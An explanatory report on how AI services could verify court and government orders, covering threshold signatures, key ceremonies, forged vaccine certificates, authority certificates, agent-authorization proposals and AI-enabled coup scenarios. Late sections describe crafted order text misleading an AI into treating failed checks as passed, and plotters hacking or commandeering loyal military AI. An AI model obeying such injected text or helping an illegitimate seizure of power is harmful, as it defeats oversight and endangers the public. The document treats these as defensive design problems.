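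Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* interprets the decision as letting courts look into a president's motives, but acknowledges a narrower reading, that the Court only set a high standard for removing a governor. Adrian Vermeule, a conservative law professor who dislikes the result, also thinks the decision weakens the presumption of regularity.

These rulings are about how judges treat the government in litigation. They don't allow a company to ignore a subpoena just because courts elsewhere have stopped trusting the department that sent it. A company with a specific reason to doubt a subpoena can already ask a court to block or narrow it before the deadline.

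A company can also borrow a precaution from Judge Christine O'Hearn in New Jersey, who announced that she would no longer accept the government's statements of fact unless someone with personal knowledge made them under oath. A company usually can't insist on an oath, but it can ask to speak to the official who approved the order.

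## Can an order be made to need several officials' keys?

A clerk who has Judge Keller's card and PIN can sign an order in her name. If the order also needed a colleague's key, the clerk would have to get hold of a second card.

Requiring several keys would also suit decisions that no official can make alone. Appeal panels, cabinets and election commissions decide by vote, but an ordinary signing certificate names one person. If only the presiding judge signs a panel's judgment, the signature doesn't show whether the other judges agreed or even knew about it. An organisation's seal names the right body, but a single employee may be able to apply it.

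### Three ways to combine keys

Suppose Judge Keller joins an appeal panel with Judges Brandt and Costa, and any two of them can decide a case.

In the simplest design, each judge who approves the order signs it separately. The recipient's software checks each signature and then applies a rule, such as requiring signatures from at least two of three named judges. This works with existing certificates, but the recipient needs an up-to-date list of the panel's members.

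With an aggregated signature, software merges the judges' signatures into one short value and attaches a list of who signed. The file is smaller, but the recipient still needs the rule and the judges' public keys.

With a threshold signature, the panel has one public key and each judge holds a share of the private key. Any two judges can jointly produce one ordinary signature. More generally, any t of n holders can sign, where t is the threshold. EU law would probably treat the result as a seal, since the key belongs to the panel and no judge has sole control of it.

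The designs differ in how much they reveal about who signed. Separate and aggregated signatures identify the signers, but a missing name could mean dissent, illness or a vacancy. An ordinary threshold signature doesn't show which judges took part. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) describes a compromise that Boneh and Komlo proposed in 2022, in which the public can't identify the signers but someone with a tracing key can. A court could give that key to an inspector who investigates misconduct.

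An official's signature doesn't always mean they voted for the decision. In German civil courts, every judge who took part in a decision signs the judgment, including any who were outvoted, and the vote stays secret. If only the majority signed with their own keys, the signatures would reveal how each judge voted.

### Splitting a key into shares

Threshold signatures rely on secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. In this small example, all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11, so 13 counts as 2.

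The panel's private key is 7. A dealer picks a random number, 3, and hides the key in the line 7 + 3x. Each judge gets one point on the line:

- Keller, at x = 1, gets 7 + 3 = 10.
- Brandt, at x = 2, gets 7 + 6 = 13, which counts as 2.
- Costa, at x = 3, gets 7 + 9 = 16, which counts as 5.

The key is the line's value at x = 0, which nobody receives. Two points determine a line, so any two judges can calculate the key from their shares. One share alone reveals nothing about the key, because every possible key has a line that passes through Keller's share, 10. If the key were 4, for example, the line would be 4 + 6x.

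Keller and Costa can recover the key by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. The weights depend only on which judges take part. Keller's is 3 ÷ (3 − 1) and Costa's is 1 ÷ (1 − 3). Dividing by 2 here means multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1. The weights are therefore 7 and 5:

(7 × 10) + (5 × 5) = 95 = (8 × 11) + 7

The remainder is 7, the private key. For a threshold of three, the dealer would use a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to determine.

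### How FROST signs without assembling the key

If the judges recovered the key whenever they signed, the computer that did the sum could keep a copy and sign alone afterwards. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify a method that avoids this. Their specification is also known as RFC 9591. A coordinator, which could be an ordinary court server, manages two rounds:

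1. Each participating judge's device generates two random numbers, which it will use only once. It keeps them secret and sends the coordinator public values computed from them, called commitments.
2. The coordinator sends each device the order and everyone's commitments. The device computes a hash of the combined commitments, the panel's public key and the order. It uses this hash, its random numbers, its weight and its key share to compute a signature share, sends that back, and deletes the random numbers.

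The coordinator then adds up the signature shares and checks the total with the panel's public key.

Suppose the hash is 2. To simplify, give each judge one random number, 4 for Keller and 9 for Costa.

- Keller's device computes 4 + (2 × 7 × 10) = 144, which counts as 1.
- Costa's device computes 9 + (2 × 5 × 5) = 59, which counts as 4.
- The coordinator adds 1 and 4 to get 5.

Someone who held the whole key, 7, could use the random number 4 + 9 = 13, which counts as 2. They would then compute 2 + (2 × 7) = 16, which also counts as 5. The judges have produced the same signature without any computer calculating the 7. The random numbers prevent the coordinator from working out the judges' key shares from the 1 and the 4. A device that reused its random numbers could expose its share.

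The dealer in this example knew the whole key, so the judges would have to trust the dealer to delete it. They can avoid this by creating the shares together. Each judge picks a random line and sends every colleague one point on it. Each judge then adds the points they received to one from their own line. The totals are shares of a key that nobody has ever seen.

According to Connolly and colleagues, a forger who controls the coordinator and one signer fewer than the threshold still cannot forge a signature. But a single signer can block a signing attempt by refusing to take part or sending a wrong value. The coordinator can identify a wrong value and try again with another judge.

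One version of FROST produces signatures that recipients can check with existing software for Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve method. But a signature made by two judges looks the same as one made by somebody with the whole key, so an AI service would have to rely on the court or its certification authority to confirm that the key is split.

### Standards in 2026

NIST has not yet standardised a threshold signature scheme. In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited cryptographers to submit designs, which NIST will use as reference material for future recommendations. NIST lists 60 preliminary proposals, received in three rounds of 26, 10 and 24. Some are for encryption or supporting tools instead of signatures.

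The original deadline for complete submissions was 19 October, but NIST later said it would confirm the deadlines only after the last preview talks, on 13 October. Brandão and Peralta expected a first report in about 2027. A separate NIST document on the family of signatures that includes FROST has been a draft since 2022, according to NIST's publication list.

A quantum computer could break FROST, so a court that adopted it now would probably have to replace it by 2035. At least three of the proposals are for threshold versions of ML-DSA, the post-quantum standard.

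### Key ceremonies and election trustees

The best-known signing system that requires several people protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into network addresses. The DNS root key is the trust anchor for signed records throughout the system. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the device that holds this key. The officers must come from separate organisations that are independent of those running the root.

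The device contains the whole private key and the officers' cards only switch the device on, so this isn't a threshold signature. The PIN is public, since the policy sets it to "11223344" for every card. The security comes from locked safes, witnesses and logs. The policy uses secret sharing only for recovery, where five of seven other people must combine their shares to restore the key that protects the backups.

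IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS* (2020) requires at least seven people from four different roles to reach and use the device that holds the key. Assuming a 5% rate of dishonesty, it calculates that the chance that enough of them are dishonest to misuse the key is below one in a million. For the officers alone, the chance that at least three of seven are dishonest is about 1 in 266. The calculation also assumes that each person's honesty is independent of the others', which is a weak assumption for a commission whose members all owe their posts to the same politician.

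The ceremonies are slow and public. At IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), scheduled for four hours on 12 August, participants signed the keys for the last quarter of the year. IANA broadcast it live and published the script, logs and camera footage. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), the file to be signed is ready a month or two beforehand. A court can't prepare an emergency injunction that far ahead, or broadcast the signing of a sealed warrant.

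Some online elections split a decryption key among trustees so that no one person can read individual votes. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) required all three of its trustees to decrypt the results of its 2025 election. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee lost his key, so nobody could read the results. The association reran the election and allowed any two of three trustees to decrypt the results. It also replaced the trustee who had lost his key and wrote down procedures for handling keys, according to DIGIT.

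heise online's *WTF* points out that the cryptographers had worried more about trustees colluding than about locking themselves out. The table shows how the two risks trade off if each keyholder independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest and a 5% chance of losing their key.

| Keys needed | Chance that dishonest holders can act alone | Chance that lost keys block everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
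| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14% |

An order requires more than getting enough keyholders together, because the members of a court or commission have to judge whether the order itself is right. Election trustees, by contrast, only open a result that the voters have already decided.

### Votes, quorums and vacancies

A threshold signature guarantees that somebody used at least the required number of key shares to sign this exact order. It can't express every rule about how an official body makes decisions.

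A fixed threshold suits the US Federal Election Commission, which has six seats and needs four votes for its most important decisions, however many members attend. It doesn't suit a five-member body that has a quorum of three and decides by a majority of those present. Two votes are enough if three members attend, but three are needed if all five do. A threshold of two would let two members who had lost a vote sign an order anyway, while a threshold of three would mean that a lawful two-to-one decision needed the signature of the member who voted against it.

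Vacancies can make it harder to decide how many keys an order should need. The National Labor Relations Board, a US agency with five seats, delegated its powers to three of its members. One of the three left, and the other two decided almost 600 cases over 27 months. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the two had no power to do so. If the Board had used digital signatures, whoever set up the keys would have had to decide whether two members were enough before the Court ruled on it. All of the decisions would have carried valid signatures if any two of the three members could sign, but none would have if all three keys were required.

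A keyholder can also die before an order is released. In *Yovino v. Rizo* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that an appeals court could not count the vote of a judge who died 11 days before the court filed its decision, because judges may change their minds until a decision is released. If the judge had already signed the decision digitally, his signature would still have been mathematically valid.

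Recusal, when a judge withdraws from a case because of a conflict of interest, raises a similar problem. FROST doesn't prevent a recused judge's share from working, because signers are chosen outside the protocol. A recipient who knew about the recusal could spot the judge's name among separate signatures, but a threshold signature doesn't show who signed, so they would have to rely on the court to have kept that judge out.

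### When the members change

If Judge Brandt retires, the panel can issue new shares without changing its public key. It hides the same 7 in a new line, such as 7 + 5x, which gives Keller 1, Brandt's successor 6 and Costa 0. Brandt's old share does not work with the new ones. Combined with Keller's new share, it gives 0 instead of 7.

But any two old shares still give 7, so Keller and Costa must delete theirs. If two retired judges keep their old shares, they can sign as the panel. The panel then needs a new key, and the certification authority has to revoke the old certificate. Courts would also need to know where the current shares are. IANA, for example, checks once a year that each holder of a recovery share still has it.

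With separate signatures, each judge keeps their own key, and when a judge is replaced, the court only has to change the list of members. Every recipient must get the new list, though, or they will reject the new judge's signatures and may keep accepting the old judge's.

### Urgent orders

FROST's two rounds could take seconds if the judges are online, but finding two judges at midnight may take hours. The law often provides for such cases. In the US federal courts of appeals, a single judge may consider an urgent request to suspend a ruling when there is no time to assemble a panel. An AI that always required two keys would reject that judge's order. If it accepted one key whenever an order was marked urgent, a thief with one judge's card could mark a forged order urgent. A court could limit this risk with a separate emergency key that is valid only for short, temporary orders, but recipients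 would have to know and enforce that limit.

Since April 2020, IANA's policy has allowed operators to sign for additional future periods if they fear an emergency will prevent later ceremonies. Judges who signed ahead in this way would be signing orders before the contents were written.

### Collusion and shared offices

No threshold protects against collusion by enough keyholders to meet it. If Keller and Costa agree to issue an unlawful order, their signature will be valid and Brandt can't stop it. With a threshold signature, Brandt may not be able to show from the file that he didn't take part. Requiring all three keys would give Brandt a veto, but he could also block lawful orders the other two had approved.

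A threshold requires a certain number of keys, so one person who holds enough of them can meet it alone. For example, a registry clerk who keeps two judges' cards and PINs to save time can sign for the panel. An intruder could do the same by breaking into a server that stores every judge's share.

IANA reduces this risk by allowing each person only one trusted role and repeating background checks at least every five years. A court could similarly forbid staff to hold judges' cards and keep each share on a separate device. It would also have to make sure each judge read the order before approving it. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers' software check a message before signing, rather than sign whatever the coordinator sends. Software could confirm that an order has the right form and case number, but if two judges approve the order without reading it, the clerk who drafted it has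 in effect made the decision.

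## What can an AI establish about an order, and what does a valid signature leave open?

Even if many officials sign an order, their signatures are only part of the case for obeying it. An AI also needs to establish what office each signer holds, what powers that office has and what has happened since the signing, and each of these requires different evidence.

### From a key to a lawful order

| Claim | Evidence an AI could consult | Typical failure |
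|---|---|---|
| Someone signed these bytes with this key | The signature and the public key | The key is weak, or the validator has a fault |
| An authority certified the key to this person | The certificate chain, trust anchor and revocation data | The issuer believed an impostor |
| This person used the key | The issuing body's log, or a call to that body | A clerk or a thief used the card |
| The person held this office at the time | An official gazette, a court's list of judges, or a signed attestation | The appointment had ended |
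| The office may issue such an order | The statute, and the rules on which body handles what | A prosecutor demands something only a judge can order |
| The order is lawful | Court decisions and a lawyer's opinion | The investigators misled the judge |
| The order is still in force | The docket or the court registry | A higher court has suspended it |

Software can check the first two claims within seconds, using the file and some public data. The evidence for the other five is in other people's records, and much of it isn't in a form that software can process reliably.

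An order can be binding even if the first two claims fail, as with a US search warrant signed in ink. The judge's decision binds the recipient, and a digital signature is only evidence that the judge made that decision.

The recipient usually can't decide for itself whether an order is lawful. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the US Supreme Court upheld the contempt convictions of civil rights marchers who had disobeyed a constitutionally doubtful injunction, holding that they should have challenged it in court first. If an AI concludes that an order is unlawful, its operator therefore needs a lawyer quickly.

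### Adolf Hitler's vaccination certificate

In October 2021 a valid EU Digital COVID Certificate in the name of Adolf Hitler, born on 1 January 1900, began circulating online. The certificates were digitally signed QR codes that people showed to travel or enter restaurants, and a code that worked in one EU country worked in all 27. Italy's official app accepted the Hitler code when the security news site Threatpost (2021) scanned it. Germany's app accepted it too, and a certificate for Mickey Mouse also worked. According to The Irish Times' *Covid pass for double-jabbed ‘Adolf Hitler’ subject of Dutch inquiry*, a seller on a hacker forum had offered working codes in any name for €300.

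Early reports attributed the false certificates to a stolen private key. The European Commission then said that, on the available information, nobody had compromised the keys. It said the certificates came from people "with valid credentials to access the national IT systems", or from someone misusing such credentials. The Connexion's *France and Poland open probe into Hitler and Spongebob health passes* reports that both countries opened investigations, and that the authorities deactivated a North Macedonian portal that experts suspected had been left unprotected.

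The apps correctly confirmed that a genuine health authority's key had signed the data and that nobody had changed the data since. But they couldn't check whether the person named had been vaccinated. A court's signing system has the same weakness if a staff member can enter an order that no judge has made.

The name revealed that this certificate was fraudulent, but one in the buyer's own name would have aroused no suspicion. *COVID-19 vaccination certificates in the Darkweb* (2021) found that most of the sellers it studied claimed to have access to an issuing system, either through health workers or by hacking, though they may have been lying about their methods.

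How the issuer can recover from such an incident depends on its cause, as Educated Guesswork's *The EU vaccine passport compromise and how to (maybe) fix it* explained before the cause was known. A thief who has the key can sign any number of certificates with any date, so the issuer has to revoke the key, which also invalidates every legitimate certificate signed with it. If someone has only misused the issuing system, the issuer can stop the misuse, compare its records with the certificates it signed, and revoke the false ones.

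The EU system apparently had no standard way to cancel a single certificate, so member states agreed to block the two known false ones in their apps. In March 2022 the Commission adopted a mechanism that made a certificate revoked in one country show as invalid in the others, according to GTP Headlines' *New EU Mechanism Detects Fake Covid Certificates* (2022). A court could prepare for the same problem by keeping a list of every order it signs. If a clerk misused the system, the court could then identify the false orders without revoking the judge's certificate.

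### Authority in a form that machines can check

Computer scientists have tried for decades to express a signer's authority, not just the signer's name, in a form that software can check. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992), by Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, sets out an influential logic for this. Its "principals" can be people, roles, organisations or communication channels, and it treats a key as a kind of channel. If one principal "speaks for" another, software may treat the first one's statements as the second's.

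For an order from Judge Keller, the reasoning would run like this:

1. The key speaks for Anna Keller.
2. Anna Keller, acting as a judge, speaks for the court.
3. Someone used the key to sign "disclose the messages" in the role of judge.
4. Therefore, the court has ordered the company to disclose the messages.

The role in step 3 prevents software from treating a judge's private letters as court orders. An ordinary certificate supports step 1, but step 2 needs a statement from a body that knows who the judges are. In its simplest form, "speaks for" covers every statement the judge makes in her role. A judge who may issue search warrants could then apparently also grant divorces, unless somebody defined a narrower role.

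An authorization certificate states what the holder of a key may do. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999), the main document of the Simple Public Key Infrastructure project, describes such certificates. An early draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, states that "Establishing identity is not the problem of interest." An SPKI certificate can grant a permission directly to a key for a stated period and specify whether the holder may pass it on. Software combines two certificates by keeping only what both allow.

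| | Authority granted | May pass it on | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts authority to a regional court | Orders for subscriber details or messages | Yes | January to December 2026 |
| Regional court to Judge Keller | Orders for messages, or to search homes | No | March 2026 to March 2027 |
| Combined result for Judge Keller | Orders for messages | No | March to December 2026 |

The result excludes the power to search homes because the regional court never had that power to give. This comes closer to representing legal competence than anything in the certificates that German or US officials use today. But someone would have to turn a country's rules on competence into a list of permissions and update it whenever the law changed. Many powers also depend on facts that a certificate can't contain, such as where a suspect lives or whether a case is urgent. SPKI remained an experimental specification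 and was never widely used.

A more modest solution is an attribute certificate, a signed statement that a person has a certain role. It contains no public key of its own. The internet standard for these certificates compares an identity certificate to a passport and an attribute certificate to a visa, which usually comes from a different authority and expires sooner. A justice ministry could give a judge a new attribute certificate every month while her identity certificate lasted for years, so her proof of office would expire soon after she stopped being a judge.

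Portugal has a national system of this kind, the Sistema de Certificação de Atributos Profissionais. People who sign with their citizen card or mobile digital key can add a professional capacity, such as lawyer, engineer or company director, which the relevant professional body or register confirms. A recipient can therefore learn the capacity in which somebody signed, but software would still need a separate set of legal rules to determine which orders the holder of a public office may issue.

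### Proposals for AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Several recent designs apply these ideas to AI agents, which are systems that act on someone's behalf. These designs are mostly meant to control what an agent may do for its user or employer. A company that receives an official order has a different problem, because the government isn't its employer, but some of the same methods could apply.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends the technology that lets people log in to one website through another. A user signs a token that identifies the user and the agent and can limit what the agent may do. The paper recommends enforcing limits on data and tools through structured rules, because an AI can misread permissions written in ordinary language.

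*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a signed "mandate" that lists the tools an agent may use and the conditions for using them. An agent can pass on only the same or narrower permissions, much as in SPKI. The signer can use an EU certificate, an organisation's seal or a wallet attestation, so a ministry could in principle issue a mandate. Software would check the ministry's signature but not whether the ministry had legal authority to grant those permissions.

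*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the ChainIT Authority Protocol, a commercial system for payments. The system checks authority at the moment of the transaction, because a finance director's signature can still be genuine after the company has reduced the director's spending limit. Each approval covers one exact transaction and works only once. Official orders need a similar check on the day of compliance, since an official's powers can change too.

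Two other proposals aim to prove that a request satisfies a written policy. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) turns the policy into arithmetic in which 0 means true and any positive number means false. "Equals" becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

The method could express a simplified version of the EU rule on European Production Orders, under which a judge can demand subscriber details or messages but a prosecutor can demand only subscriber details. Let r be 1 for a judge and 2 for a prosecutor, and let d be 1 for subscriber details and 2 for messages. The rule becomes:

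(r − 1)² × [(r − 2)² + (d − 1)²]

If a prosecutor wants subscriber details, the result is 1 × (0 + 0) = 0, so the order satisfies the rule. If a prosecutor wants messages, the result is 1 × (0 + 1) = 1, so the order breaks it. A judge's order always gives 0. A short cryptographic proof can show that the result is 0 without the recipient repeating the calculation. But the recipient still needs evidence that r is 1, and Gabbay acknowledges that a proof doesn't show that the policy is the right one.

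Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, built a working prototype that can also keep some of the evidence secret. Over 20 runs, generating a proof took an average of 352 milliseconds and checking one took 309. Secrecy could help with sealed orders, because a court could prove that an order met certain conditions without revealing the investigators' evidence. The researchers note that nobody has independently audited the prototype's cryptography, that it doesn't tie a proof to the circumstances of a request, and that it can't ensure that the agent then does what the proof authorised.

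| Proposal | What its designers tested or showed | Whose authority it covers |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | A design, with example uses and a legal analysis | Users and organisations |
| Racioppi | An unfinished system and a plan for measuring it | People, companies and organisational roles |
| Blackburn and colleagues | A design and an illustrative payment scenario | Companies, their staff and their agents |
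| Gabbay | A theorem and small arithmetic examples | Whatever the written policy covers |
| Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | A prototype, timed in one configuration | Whatever the written policy covers |

None of these five proposals establishes that a public office has the legal power it claims. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, find the same gap in current agent protocols, which can show that an agent had technical permission but not "under what legal authority" it acted. They propose registering each AI system to a legally responsible person and checking its actions against the legislation and court decisions in force at the time. Their proposal comes closest to public law, but they list practical testing as an open question.

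Chains of delegation are another weak point. Public authority usually depends on such a chain, for example from a constitution to a parliament, to a ministry, to an official. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources in *AI Identity* and found no technical standard that covers the full process of delegation.

### How the result should reach the AI

A statement in an order that its signature is valid proves nothing, so a separate program should validate the file and report the result over a channel the sender can't write to.

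The process could work like this:

1. The service sends the file to the validator before the AI acts on it. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026), a design for business software, applies a similar rule, under which no instruction reaches planning or execution until it passes verification.
2. The validator produces a record with the file's hash, the result, the signature's legal grade, the named signer, any proven signing time and the age of the revocation data.
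3. The service gives the AI this record in a part of its input reserved for the operator. It supplies the order separately and marks it as untrusted.
4. Before any drastic action, such as releasing messages, another ordinary program reads the record directly and blocks the action if the required checks are missing.

The fourth step is needed because marking text as untrusted may not be enough. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) points out that a language model processes its tool definitions and a user's text as the same kind of token sequence. A cleverly written order might therefore lead the AI to treat a failed check as passed, but it couldn't mislead a program that reads only the validator's record. Racioppi's design likewise keeps AI models out of the authorisation decision entirely.

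The record should also list what nobody has checked. If it contains only the word "valid", the AI may assume the order is lawful. An entry such as "signer's office: not checked" would show the AI what it still has to find out.

Courts could make orders easier for software to process by signing a structured list of the account, dates and type of data. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for controlling robots, signs a structured mission and keeps the ordinary-language request only as an explanation for people. For court orders, one risk is that a judge might read and approve the prose while the company's software acts on a list that differs from it, so the court would have to check that the two match.

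AI developers have published general rules for unverified claims of authority. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. Claude should treat instructions in a shared document as information, not as commands, and can be less wary of an unverified message that asks it to be more careful. OpenAI's Model Spec gives instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool results no authority by default. These rules cover who may instruct the model, not how to authenticate a court order.

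Under such rules, a model that finds a court order in an email should report it to its operator instead of obeying it. The exception for cautious requests is useful here too. If an unverified order tells a company to preserve a customer's files, the company can usually do so without much trouble while it investigates, but if the order is to delete them, the company should wait until it has verified the order.

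### One order, every check

Suppose an AI service in Germany receives an order on 5 May 2026 to disclose one customer's messages from April within ten days. Judge Keller signed it the day before, and the signature has a trusted timestamp from 10:02 that morning. The service works through the claims in turn:

1. **The bytes and the key.** The validator returns "total-passed" and grades the signature as qualified.
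2. **The key and the person.** The certificate names Anna Keller, runs until 31 May and leads to a provider on the German trusted list. The provider hasn't revoked it.
3. **The use of the key.** An employee calls the court on a number from its official website, and the registry confirms that the judge made the order.
4. **The office.** Every German court adopts a yearly plan that assigns its work to particular judges, and people can inspect it at the court. The plan lists Keller as an investigating judge.
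5. **The power.** The AI finds the statute the order cites and confirms that an investigating judge can order the disclosure of messages. It also checks that the order is addressed to this company.
6. **Lawfulness.** A company lawyer finds no reason to challenge the order, although the lawyer can't see the investigators' evidence.
7. **Current force.** The registry reports no appeal or suspension.

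The company can now comply with reasonable confidence. The signature check gives the same result in each of the following variations, but the company should not simply comply.

**Replay.** The company discloses the messages on 12 May. On 20 May someone with a copy of the order sends it again, with a covering email asking for the messages to be sent to a different address. The file is genuine and unchanged, so the signature passes again. The company needs a log of the orders it has already carried out.

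Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández prevent replay in a similar way. Each request contains a number that can be used only once, and the gateway rejects any request that reuses a number or falls outside a set period. A court order may not have such a number, but the case number and date can often serve instead. Logging a hash of the whole file isn't enough, because a forger could change the hash by adding a harmless comment to the file. When a duplicate arrives, the company should ask the court about it, since the court may have lost the reply and sent the order again.

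**A later stay.** The company makes its checks on 5 May and plans to release the messages on 12 May. On 6 May an appeal court suspends the order. The company has to ask the registry again immediately before the release, because an order's status can change after the checks. The order concerns a secret investigation, so a public docket probably wouldn't show the suspension.

The company also has to authenticate the suspension, because a suspect could forge one to delay the investigation. While it checks, it can preserve the messages without disclosing them.

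**An expired mandate.** Keller's temporary assignment as an investigating judge ended on 30 April, but her certificate is still valid. The company would discover the problem from an up-to-date copy of the court's plan, but could miss it if it used the January version.

The timestamp doesn't show whether she signed too late, because she could have signed on 29 April, while she still held the post. Even if she signed on 4 May, the order isn't necessarily void. American courts, for example, sometimes uphold the acts of a person who appeared to hold an office but whose appointment was defective. The company should ask its lawyer and the court about this well before the deadline.

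### Coups and officials with genuine keys

Authority checks could become much more important if AI systems replace soldiers and civil servants. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that even dictators now depend on other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. A leader whose AI workforce was loyal only to them would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

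If a military AI system obeyed anyone who could send it commands, plotters would only have to break into its communications, which is a strong reason to make AI systems require legitimate authority. Forethought describes a similar case, in which plotters hack autonomous weapons that the state has already deployed. Requiring valid signatures would make that harder. If the system also checked whether an order fell within the powers of the sender's office, it would have grounds to refuse a real general's order to arrest the members of parliament.

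However, the people who seize power may be genuine officials with valid keys. Forethought gives three scenarios in which AI becomes too loyal to institutional leaders, all of whom really hold their positions. In one, a military buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule about which comes first. The head of state could sign an illegal order with the correct key, and the order would pass every check of the signature and the office.

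South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. He was the president, so a digital signature on the decree would have been valid. The National Assembly voted within hours to demand an end to martial law, and he lifted it early the next morning. The Constitutional Court later removed him from office, finding that the declaration had violated the constitution. An AI that had checked only the signature would have had no reason to hesitate, and it might have helped keep Assembly members from entering the building to vote.

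Signatures could even help a leader who controls the public-key infrastructure. That leader could revoke the certificates of uncooperative judges and have new ones issued to loyal replacements. An AI that accepted only valid signatures would then ignore the original judges' orders to stop. One defence is to give courts and parliaments trust anchors that the executive can't revoke. Another is to require more than one branch of government to approve the most dangerous orders.

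Forethought also recommends that AI systems follow the law, that militaries buy AI from several providers, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable to courts and elections, and acts openly, none of which a valid signature can establish.

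These measures may fail if the other institutions yield to pressure. In Forethought's scenario, a popular president demands loyal AI throughout the executive branch, and the judiciary allows it under pressure. The president's order and the court's approval would then both be genuine. An AI could be told to judge legitimacy for itself in such a case, but it might wrongly judge a lawful government illegitimate, and every copy could make the same mistake.
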